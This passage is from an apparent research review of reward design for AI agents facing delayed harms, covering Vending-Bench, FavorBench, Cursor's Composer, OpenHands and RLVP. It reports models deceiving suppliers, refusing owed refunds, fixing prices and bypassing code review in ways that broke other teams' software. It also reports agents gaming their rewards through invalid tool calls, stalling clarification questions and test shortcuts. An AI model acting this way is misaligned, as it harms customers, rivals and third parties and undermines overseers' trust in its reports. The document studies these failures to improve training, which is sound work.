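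Other developers reward quality directly at grading time. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a method that ranks a group of solutions by quality and moves credit from the worse to the better. Xiaomi used it to train its MiMo-V2.6 models, and in a controlled comparison it raised pass rates on one benchmark in the later stages of training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style. These rewards depend on judging which code will cause trouble, and erosion shows how easily a reasonable measure can get this wrong. In a simulated business, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) found that training on a daily stand-in for success raised daily scores but lowered profit over 90 days.

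### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Training could also penalize an agent for damage to later tasks without having it do those tasks. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) proposed adding a reward for how well the agent could carry out possible later tasks from the state it leaves behind. They call this kind of harm a side effect. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't later put flowers in the vase.

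When the agent finishes in state *s*, the added reward is:

r_aux(s) = β · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task *i*, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best possible agent would need to complete it from *s*. The discount γ makes a task worth less the more steps it takes, and an impossible task is worth nothing. β sets how much later tasks count relative to the current one. In states before the final one, the agent receives the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ.

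In the code-search problem, suppose three of ten equally likely next tasks add a language. Each of the three takes 20 steps if the code has a flexible design and 60 if Python is hard-coded. At γ = 0.99, finishing in 20 steps is worth 0.82 and finishing in 60 is worth 0.55, so hard-coding lowers the added reward by 0.3 × 0.27 × β, or about 0.08β. The agent gets this lower reward at the end of the first task, although it will never see the second.

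The basic version also gives the agent an incentive to interfere with other people, because their actions affect which tasks remain possible. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. If a customer eats the dish at the end of the belt, no later task can involve that dish, so the agent earns more by taking it off the belt first. In a shared codebase, the same incentive could lead an agent to stop a colleague from deleting an old module that the agent might use later.

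Krakovna and colleagues address this with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The formula then uses the larger of two step counts, one from the agent's state and one from the state the default would have produced by the same time. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks that need it are worth zero whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to interfere. They prove this for environments without randomness.

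They run the default from the start of the episode, which matters for delayed harm. In their example, an agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind then knocks over a vase. If the baseline restarts at every step, it includes the broken vase once the door is open, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A default run from the start compares the outcome with never having opened the door, so the broken vase counts as a loss.

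In small grid worlds, an agent without the added reward caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box tests and two in a puzzle with two boxes. An agent with the added reward, using the exact method and a baseline, caused none and left the sushi alone. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. On a larger puzzle, where the exact method ran out of memory, an agent using the approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the added reward.

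Codebases pose two difficulties that grid worlds don't. Nobody can list every possible next task or compute the best way to do it, so a developer would have to sample plausible requests and run an agent on each. Doing nothing is also a weak baseline for new code. In the code-search problem, it leaves an empty folder, and building a tool that supports an extra language from there might take 100 steps. Both the flexible and the hard-coded design take fewer, so the formula treats them alike and the 0.08β penalty disappears. With this baseline, the method penalizes damage to existing code but misses poor work on new code. Pan and colleagues' comparison with the developers' own code suggests a better baseline, but they used it only for evaluation.

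*Be Considerate* (2021) describes the added reward as based on the agent's *own* ability to complete possible future tasks. Suppose the agent moves the program's settings to an odd place and records the location in its private notes. It can still change a setting in 10 steps, so its added reward doesn't fall, even though a team without the notes might need 60.

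## Long simulations in which others bear the cost: Vending-Bench and FavorBench

Tangled code causes an agent trouble only if the same agent has to work on it again. An agent that runs a business for a year is certain to face the results of its earlier decisions, because if it overpays a supplier in January, it has less money in June. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built Vending-Bench to test how well agents run a business over a simulated year. FavorBench, a 2026 benchmark of agents sharing a codebase, covers far less time, but its agents can break software belonging to teams that take no part in their conversation. Both benchmarks evaluate finished models, though a developer could train on either by using its score as the reward.

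### A year of trading in about a day

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it fails to pay for ten days. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets the prices. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, lists the day, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can arrive late or fail, and customers demand refunds.

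The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the average over five runs. The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, tells it to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance".

In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), co-founder of Andon Labs, lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on his slide. A run covers a simulated year, with five or six turns per day. At KLong's pace of about 44 seconds a turn, that year would take roughly 24 hours. If a disk failed three simulated weeks after an agent deleted the backup job, the failure would come after about an hour and a half of computing. A company could run many such years side by side and update the model daily, but this would take a lot of computing power, since one run uses 60 to 100 million tokens.

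### How the agents treated customers, suppliers and rivals

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished with about $8,017, compared with about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. reported those figures and Andon Labs' judgement that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models". Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, which Claude World quotes, it listed refund avoidance as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

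It also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. In fact it had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The lie got it a 40% price cut. In other negotiations it cited competing quotes that appear nowhere in the simulation's data.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same location, where they can email, trade with and pay one another. There, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the model also sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors who were desperate for stock.

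Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including forming cartels, lying about refunds and using supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, Opus 4.8 showed only price-fixing, and less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but better conduct may not be the reason. At its highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often.

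Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier pattern, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could control. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

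Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered passing off a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". Another time, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs attributes much of this rationalizing to the model's awareness that it was in a simulation.

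In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in runs without rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke cooperative agreements with rival agents and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. The broken agreements must come from the Arena, since the record runs had no rivals. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

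Opus 5 came second in that month's Arena round with about $7,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A made-up example shows why that could be profitable. Suppose the three agents each sell 10 bottles a day at $2.15, and customers switch to whoever is cheapest. If Sol cut its price by one cent, it would go from 10 sales a day at a 65-cent profit to 30 at a 64-cent profit, raising its daily profit from $6.50 to $19.20. Its rivals would sell nothing until they noticed.

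### Which acts the simulation made costly

| What the agent did | What it gained | Later cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refused refunds | Hundreds of dollars over the year (Opus 4.6) | None reported |
| Lied to suppliers | A 40% price cut in one case (Opus 4.6) | None reported |
| Fixed prices | Higher margins while the agreement held | A partner could undercut it, as Sol did |
| Sold to desperate rivals at a markup | The markup | None reported |
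| Broke an agreement with rivals | Sales taken from rivals | Rivals could retaliate, but Sol still won its round |
| Trusted suppliers too much | Nothing | Lost money (GPT-5.1) |

The last row shows that a mistake in the simulation can be expensive. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 struggled mostly because it trusted its environment and suppliers too much, and in one case it paid a supplier before it had an order specification. An agent that believes a dishonest supplier loses money within the simulated year, but no comparable loss is reported for an agent that deceives an honest one.

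Refunds show how the gap arises. In the simulation, customers complain and the agent decides whether to refund them. If the list of influences on sales is complete, refusing a refund doesn't affect later sales, so it raises the final balance by the full amount of the refund, however long the simulation runs.

Adding a reputation effect would help, but only for part of the year. Suppose each refused $3.50 refund cost the business 2 cents of profit on every later day. A refusal on day 30 would lose $6.70 over the remaining 335 days, so paying the customer would be more profitable. A refusal on day 300 would lose only $1.30. From day 190 onwards, refusing would not lower the final balance, because the profit lost over the remaining 175 days or fewer would be at most $3.50.

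Agents could do well without misconduct, however. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs later found that GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, which is consistent with his claim. Fable 5, which proposed all the cartels in its five Arena runs, finished behind both of its rivals.

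The instruction to do whatever it takes also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A player may bluff in a board game without being dishonest elsewhere, and an agent that knows its customers are simulated could see the task as a similar game. But companies will also tell agents to maximize profit, and a model with its own standards should keep to them under that instruction. GPT-5.5's record suggests that this is possible. TechRepublic cautions that the Opus 5 result does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

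### Favours that break another team's software

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) introduced FavorBench to study agents that harm others by being helpful. Each environment is a small synthetic codebase with five services. Two belong to the agents, which run on the same model, and three belong to teams that never act or speak. Each agent can edit only the files it owns, and a scripted reviewer has to make any change to files it doesn't own.

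The agents work through 12 tasks in a row. One agent, the requester, always needs a change to a file that the other agent owns. The owner has a separate task that needs only its own files. After each task, each agent receives 10 points for every hidden test its own work passes, and the agents share no reward. The reviewer responds during the first two tasks and is unavailable for the other ten.

The owner is then the only one who can make the change. Choudhury and colleagues call it a *favour* when the owner edits its file for the requester without review. The owner had permission to write to the file but bypassed the review meant to protect the file's other users.

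They define harm in terms of other parties' results. Let *s* be the state of the codebase before an edit and *s′* the state after it, and let R_k be the reward of party *k*, which depends on the files that party uses. The edit harms *k* if *k* is not the party it was meant to help and:

R_k(s′) < R_k(s)

A favour counts as harmful if an absent team's tests fail and undoing the favour fixes them. By default, the agents are not told about this harm, and it does not affect their points.

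Half of the ten later tasks are *traps*, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service and a more careful one does not. In one, the requester needs product codes padded to 10 characters. A shared function pads them to 8, and changing it to 10 alters the codes of every service that calls it. The owner could instead add an optional width that defaults to 8. Either change completes the requester's task, and the tests that agents can run still pass after the harmful one. Checkers that look only at the task often miss side effects in the same way.

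Of 400 trajectories (runs of 12 tasks) with four models, 58.8% contained at least one favour. Of the favours completed on trap tasks, 43.7% harmed an absent team, although each of those tasks had a tested safe alternative. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours on about 29% of tasks and harmed an absent team in at most 1.4% of its trap favours. The other three models harmed an absent team in 25% to 75% of theirs.

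A few early rejections by the reviewer also seem to have made two models more careful, even after the reviewer had gone. In half of the trajectories, the first two tasks were traps, and the reviewer rejected harmful changes. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then caused harm in 42.5% of its later trap favours, compared with 75.2% when the first two tasks had been harmless. For GPT-6 Luna, the rates were 25.0% and 49.7%.

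### What more time did

To see whether agents still help when time is short, Choudhury and colleagues limited the owner's turns on each task and told it how many remained. They ran this test only with GPT-6 Luna, on 20 trajectories per setting:

| Owner's turns per task | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 15 | 86% |

Favours roughly doubled between 8 and 15 turns while harm per favour stayed about the same, so total damage roughly doubled too. If favours are as common on trap tasks as on other tasks, and 45% of trap favours cause harm, then in a trajectory with five trap tasks the owner would break an absent team's software about once at 8 turns and twice at 15.

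Four turns were enough for owners to do their own work, which passed its tests 98% of the time, and also a favour. When Choudhury and colleagues told owners to help if they could, the favour rate at four turns rose from 0% to 87%. Without that instruction, owners put their own task first and helped when they had turns to spare.

Extra turns could also have made the favours safer. The absent teams' code was in the same codebase, so the owner could have read it to see who else used a setting before changing it. The constant harm rate suggests that the extra turns did not make such checks more effective. Rerunning the visible tests would not have helped, because they pass whether or not a change harms the absent teams.

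Favours also became more common as the agents worked through more tasks. With GPT-6 Luna in the default setting, favours appeared in 65% of trajectories on the first task without a reviewer and in 85% to 95% from the sixth task on. The agents remembered earlier conversations, but the codebase returned to a clean state before every task, so they had no earlier damage to repair. A longer series of tasks therefore gave them more chances to cause harm without giving them any reason to avoid it.

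### Penalties and feedback

Choudhury and colleagues then gave the agents a reason to care. In one condition, every agent in the channel lost 10 points for each absent team's test that failed, and both received a record of these losses before the next task. Two other conditions took no points away. Raw feedback listed the failing tests, the files responsible and who had changed them. Causal feedback also identified the exact line to blame. Every task in this experiment was a trap, and the model was again GPT-6 Luna with 20 trajectories per condition. The last two columns multiply out the published rates:

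| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harm among favours | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a safe favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% | 69.0% |

The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favour. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this was partly because agents cooperated less, and the requester's success fell by the same 7 points as the favour rate. But safe favours rose by 10 points, so agents were mostly finding better ways to help. In the product-code task, the owner changed the shared function when there was no penalty and added the optional width when there was one. In another task, the penalty stopped a favour that had been safe without it. The owner approved the change but didn't make it,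 and the requester kept asking a reviewer who was no longer answering.

An owner earns no points for doing a favour, so under the penalty a single broken test leaves it worse off than if it had refused. Harm still occurred on 17% of tasks, probably because the owner learned of the damage only after the task was over.

Feedback reduced harm almost as much without any loss of points, and it made agents help more often than before. But the feedback came with an instruction to take earlier failures into account, including failures that affected other teams, so some of the improvement may be due to the instruction rather than the information in the feedback.

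When the prompt forbade agents to make changes that their own task didn't need, it prevented the harm by stopping them from helping requesters. Favours disappeared, and no requester completed its task. In a separate test, a reviewer who stayed available throughout also brought favours to zero, but requesters passed 93% of the time, compared with 54% when the reviewer left after the first two tasks.

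### Time and victims as separate choices

Vending-Bench models a year and FavorBench models a single working session at a time, but neither length determines whether harm to others affects the score. In Vending-Bench, rivals' balances fall when they lose sales, and customers go without refunds, but the final score counts only the agent's own money. In FavorBench, the harm horizon is almost zero because the tests fail as soon as the edit is made. FavorBench computes the absent team's loss immediately, and changing the scoring rule was enough to make the agents bear it.

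A designer therefore has to decide how much time to simulate, whose losses to model and which of those losses to include in the reward. Simulating more time helps when a loss eventually reaches the agent, as the loss from using an unreliable supplier does. It doesn't help when a customer's loss never affects the agent's account. Modelling victims without modelling time misses delayed harms. For example, FavorBench would miss a change that passed the absent teams' tests that day but broke their service at the end of the quarter.

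### If the scores became rewards

The behaviour these benchmarks record comes from the models' earlier training and the prompts. Andon Labs writes that models turn to bad behaviour when their training environment rewards it, but its results cannot show which environment, if any, rewarded the behaviour it observed. It also speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, since the model lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud.

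In FavorBench, GPT-6 Luna could often find the safe change once its instructions made the harm matter. This doesn't show that training with the same penalty would produce an agent that looks for the safe change without being told to, and nobody appears to have run that training. At least on paper, the penalty meets the conditions for influencing an update, because the harm occurs before grading, the environment contains the victims, the grader counts their losses, and some rollouts in a group would avoid the harm.

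Training on Vending-Bench's final balance would weakly favour refusing refunds. Suppose refusing adds $300 to a year's balance, while other decisions make balances vary between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000. As in the earlier estimate for long rollouts, the algorithm would need about 700 rollouts for the $300 difference to reach twice its standard error. Each rollout would take about a day and at least 60 million tokens. The agent would mostly learn about stock and prices, while refusals slowly became more common. Subtracting unpaid refunds from the final balance would remove the incentive to refuse them without lengthening the simulation.

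## Reward from live users: Cursor's Composer

In Vending-Bench, the agent loses nothing by refusing a refund because the simulated customers, unlike real ones, don't take their business elsewhere. Cursor, a company that SpaceX acquired in August 2026, makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own model, Composer, to run the agent. Part of that training uses the reactions of people using Composer at work, so a bad edit that annoys a user can lower the reward.

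### A new version every five hours

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulation. For each task, it runs a group of rollouts on copies of a codebase and compares the results (*Composer 2 Technical Report*). Users are harder to simulate than computers, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that a model built to imitate users would bring its own errors into the training. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions, a method it first tried on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

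Each cycle starts with the version of Composer currently serving users. Software in the editor records how people respond to it, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then calculates new weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's product page still describes this practice, with several releases a day.

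Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the model Cursor is updating, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch.

Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. By the company's own figures, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post does not give starting rates or the number of users, and it does not specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

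### What a user can notice in time

Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour. The episode therefore runs from the request to that response, and the user is part of the environment.

Suppose a user asks Composer to speed up an invoice page, and the agent stores each customer's tax rate instead of looking it up every time. If the page crashes, the user complains within minutes, and the complaint can affect the next release. But if the page works, the user moves on, and the invoices only come out wrong three months later, when a tax rate changes. At one release every five hours, Cursor could have shipped about 430 newer versions by then.

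Cursor could in principle trace the wrong invoices back to the edit, but training on them would mean using data from a model 430 versions old, the kind of old data the short cycle is meant to avoid. A short training cycle therefore makes it hard to learn from delayed harms, however many users there are.

In a post on the software around its agent, Cursor describes a slower measure called "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in a codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of that software, but doesn't say in the post that it feeds into Composer's reward. Even over a long interval, Keep Rate would miss the tax problem if nobody touched the code before the tax rate changed.

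The code also affects people other than the user. In FavorBench, agents pleased the colleague who asked for a change but broke the software of teams outside the conversation. A live user in that colleague's position would be satisfied, and the reward would reflect that. The user may never hear about the broken software, or may hear only after the cycle has closed.

Live training also exposes real users to the agent's mistakes. A simulated disk can fail a thousand times without hurting anyone, but in live training the evidence that an edit was bad arrives only after somebody has had to deal with it.

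### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer twice learned to exploit its training on live users. The first exploit involved tool calls, the instructions by which the agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail to avoid a negative reward.

The habit of making broken calls probably spread because ordinary failures lowered the probability of an ordinary attempt at a hard task. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so broken calls gained some of the probability that ordinary attempts lost, even though they were discarded and changed no weights themselves. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

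Composer's second exploit was to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit gets +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept averages −0.2, so asking is better, which is sensible when the request is unclear. An edit with a 90% chance averages +0.8, so editing is better, as it is whenever the chance is above 50%. In Cursor's real reward function, a quirk that the post does not explain meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply, but Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

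Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users complain and their complaints reveal the exploit, whereas cheating in simulation just raises the model's score. The claim about simulation holds up well. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that during simulated training the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and that Cursor needed monitoring tools to find out.

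The two live exploits give less support to the second half. In both, the user didn't get the requested work right away, and the reward still didn't reflect this. The questions came to light through monitoring of the editing rate, not through complaints. A shortcut like the stored tax rate would cause no complaints during the cycle and no change in the editing rate.

### Longer tasks and rarer reactions

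Cursor expects agents to work more in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will become rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They say Cursor is adapting its training to this.

Longer tasks should bring some delayed harms within reach of the reward, as longer time limits do in simulation. But a developer who reacts every ten minutes gives 48 signals in an eight-hour day, while one who reacts every four hours gives two. Each of those two signals covers 24 times as much work, which makes it harder to assign credit to particular actions.

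In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor describes a remedy it calls targeted textual feedback. Suppose that midway through a long rollout the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers. The error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This corrects the mistake where it happened, but somebody has to recognise the mistake first. For example, it can teach the agent not to store tax rates once a developer knows that doing so causes trouble.

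Users may also be reviewing agents' code less closely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, citing Cursor's own statistics, reports that the share of developers on Cursor who let agents commit code without checking it rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. Unread code stays in the codebase by default, so if the reward counts edits that persist, bad code would earn as much as good code until something visibly broke.

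### Learning from merged code

OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, has tried to learn from what happens to code later. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, its researchers Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a *critic*, a model that estimates from a record of an agent's work how likely the agent was to succeed. They divided 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reports that it has finished.

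They used two outcomes, both based on pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, which its maintainers can merge or turn down. The first outcome is whether they merged it. The second, *code survival*, measures how much of a segment's code was still there at the merge:

survival = lines still in the final merged change / lines the segment's commits added or modified

If the agent writes 200 lines and the team rewrites 50 of them before merging, survival is 0.75.

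Wang and colleagues describe feedback in real use as delayed but give no times. A team may merge within the hour or after weeks of review, so these outcomes can reflect objections that come too late for Cursor's loop. However, both outcomes are settled at the merge, so neither reflects a bug that surfaces the next morning.

High merge rates are weak evidence of lasting code quality. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code. It treats as an open question whether the quality of accepted code lasts or problems accumulate over months of use.

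Even these early outcomes were scarce. Only 6% of segments had a merge label and 4% a survival label, partly because Wang and colleagues left a segment unlabelled when they couldn't tell which commits came from it. To use the unlabelled segments too, they defined 24 features that are visible in the conversation, such as skipped tests, a misunderstood request or a frustrated reply. A large language model marked these features on every segment without seeing the outcomes. The critic, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, learned to predict the features and the outcome together.

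The critic was only modestly accurate at predicting real outcomes. Shown one segment whose code survived and one whose code didn't, the best version ranked them correctly 69% of the time. The corresponding critic trained on merges scored 58% at predicting merges. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 45% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

The critic was more useful for choosing among several attempts at the same task. On 148 bug-fixing tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, choosing the attempt the critic ranked highest out of eight solved 73.8%, against 57.9% for a random pick and 63.6% for a critic trained without the 24 features. The critic helped little in choosing training examples. A model trained on its selections solved 239 of 500 tasks, compared with 233 before training and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. Wang and colleagues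 propose the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but these experiments didn't use it that way.

In the real-world data, segments in which the agent took risky steps without permission, such as deleting existing files, had a success rate about 5 points higher than other segments. For segments with file-management errors, the difference was about 6 points. These are correlations, and agents may take more risks in projects whose owners merge freely. Even so, rewards based on these outcomes would have given the risky segments slightly more credit.

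The table compares what the two approaches can include, judging by when each collects its signal:

| Problem with the agent's code | When it shows | Reaction within an hour | Merge and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Minutes | Yes, if the user complains | Yes, if someone fixes it before merging |
| A reviewer rejects the design | Days | No | Yes |
| A stored tax rate goes out of date | Months | No | No |
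| Tangled code slows later features | Months | No | No |
| Another team's service breaks | Varies | Only if the user hears in time | Only if someone notices before merging |

### Faithful signals and cheap signals

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba, argues that a training signal needs three qualities that are hard to combine. It has to be scalable, meaning that it can be produced in the volume training requires. It also has to be faithful to what the person wanted, and robust, meaning that it stays faithful while training pushes a model to maximise it. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but there aren't enough experts.

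The Qwen team found that even tests are not fully robust. Across three sets of bug-fixing tasks, a model trained on test results alone passed the tests using a suspected shortcut, such as looking up the published fix, in 28.6% of attempts. After the team added a monitor that read the whole rollout and penalised these acts, that share fell to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

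The team also used a language-model agent to grade whole codebases, but it sometimes repaired the code before grading it or excused failing tests. With the best instructions the team found, this grader picked the strongest of up to four candidates 67.4% of the time.

The team calls users the most faithful verifiers. It studied 535,737 rounds of conversation between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and used a language model to label each user's reaction. After the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users mostly went on to the next request when the work was good and objected when it was bad.

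The most successful method of training on these reactions raised the probability of stretches of work that users approved and lowered the probability of stretches they rejected, relative to a frozen copy of the model. On an internal benchmark, the trained model solved 28.1% of tasks, compared with 14.8% after ordinary training on the same conversations. On a public benchmark, it solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2%. In another method, dropping the rejected stretches altogether made the model worse, so the model could learn something even from work that users disliked.

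The Qwen team chose not to train a separate reward model on the feedback, because a model can exploit the differences between what users want and a fixed approximation of it, such as the OpenHands critic. Cursor gets new user reactions to every version of Composer, which should help, but it still needs rules for turning those reactions into rewards, and Composer exploited those rules. Cursor's repeated repairs fit the Qwen team's conclusion that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the grader has to change too.

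Users can judge honestly, in large numbers and without being fooled, and still judge before the harm exists, because none of these three qualities concerns when the signal arrives. On the day of the edit, they would react as neutrally to the stored tax rate as to a correct solution.

### Jobs that happen only once

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts that current methods can learn from slow outcomes at all. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise the checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Building a business or winning a court case is even harder to practise, since the result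 may take months or years and nobody can rerun either with one decision changed. He concludes that models need to learn much more from each experience, and complains that AI companies waste the experience their deployed models already gather.

Cursor is at least a partial exception to the complaint about waste. A user normally sees one answer to a request, so Cursor can't compare several rollouts of the same live task as it does in simulation. Its case also shows that a task doesn't need to be replayable if there are enough one-off attempts.

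Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all requests are easy and satisfy the user 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 30% of the time. A better habit adds 2 percentage points. If the algorithm compares answers to different requests, it needs about 4,800 requests for each version of the habit before the 2-point difference reaches twice its standard error. If it could replay the same requests with both versions, it would need about 3,000. Replaying reduces the number of requests needed, but a company with many users can do without it.

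That works because the verdicts arrive within an hour. If each result took a year, 4,800 attempts would mean 4,800 businesses or court cases, and the model would be obsolete before they ended. Dwarkesh Patel's argument still holds for outcomes this slow, despite Cursor's results. Some researchers skip the wait by simulating the user or the later outcome, but this brings back the modelling errors that Cursor set out to avoid.

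Another route is to train a critic on real outcomes, as OpenHands did. Each outcome happened only once, but the critic can score any number of new attempts, in about a second each. The same could work for slower outcomes. If someone recorded which code had caused trouble six months after the merge, a critic could learn the warning signs and score new work on the day the agent does it. The six-month wait would then delay the critic's training, but not each reward after that.

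The critic could learn only from signs that appear in the agent's session, and it would need enough examples. If one segment in 500 caused a serious fault that surfaced months later, the 151,837 segments would cause about 300 such faults. If researchers could trace 4% of those faults to the segments that caused them, the same as the share of segments that had survival labels, the critic would have about 12 examples. To get thousands, companies would have to keep records of agent sessions for months and routinely trace faults back to them.

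## Penalties charged when the act is done: RLVP and Codex's simulated user

A path penalty lowers an agent's reward as soon as the agent commits an act that tends to cause harm, such as deleting a backup job. Training then doesn't have to continue until the harm occurs or simulate the people affected. But somebody has to know in advance which acts to penalize.

### How RLVP charges for single acts

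Li and Shi designed their method, RLVP, for agents that phone banks and customer-service lines on a user's behalf. Li works at Pine AI, which offers such an agent. An agent might settle a billing dispute faster by calling outside business hours or calling the same person repeatedly, and neither would lower an outcome reward.

RLVP has two reward channels. The outcome channel rewards a rollout for completing the task, and the path channel scores each action as the agent takes it. A rule engine, an ordinary program and not a language model, examines the action and the state just before it. If the action breaks a rule, for instance by placing a call before completing a required check, the text of that action receives a penalty of −λ. If the action meets an obligation, such as the check itself, it receives a credit of +β. The algorithm scales the two channels separately before combining them,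 so that rare penalties still count beside the outcome reward.

The penalty applies to the offending action, so the other 99 turns of a 100-turn rollout aren't penalized for it. On a set of chained file tasks, training took twice as many episodes when Li and Shi instead combined the same signals into one total per rollout.

### Where the learning signal comes from

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of rollouts. To show when a path score adds something, Li and Shi write the reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ is the path score (not the TEV-Gym grade that used the same letter). The spread of rewards within the group is then:

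Var(R) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. Cov, the covariance, is positive when the rollouts that succeed also tend to have good path scores, and negative when they tend to have bad ones. If every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds, O is the same for all of them, so Var(O) and Cov(O, Φ) are both zero. An outcome reward then provides no learning signal, and any learning has to come from β²·Var(Φ).

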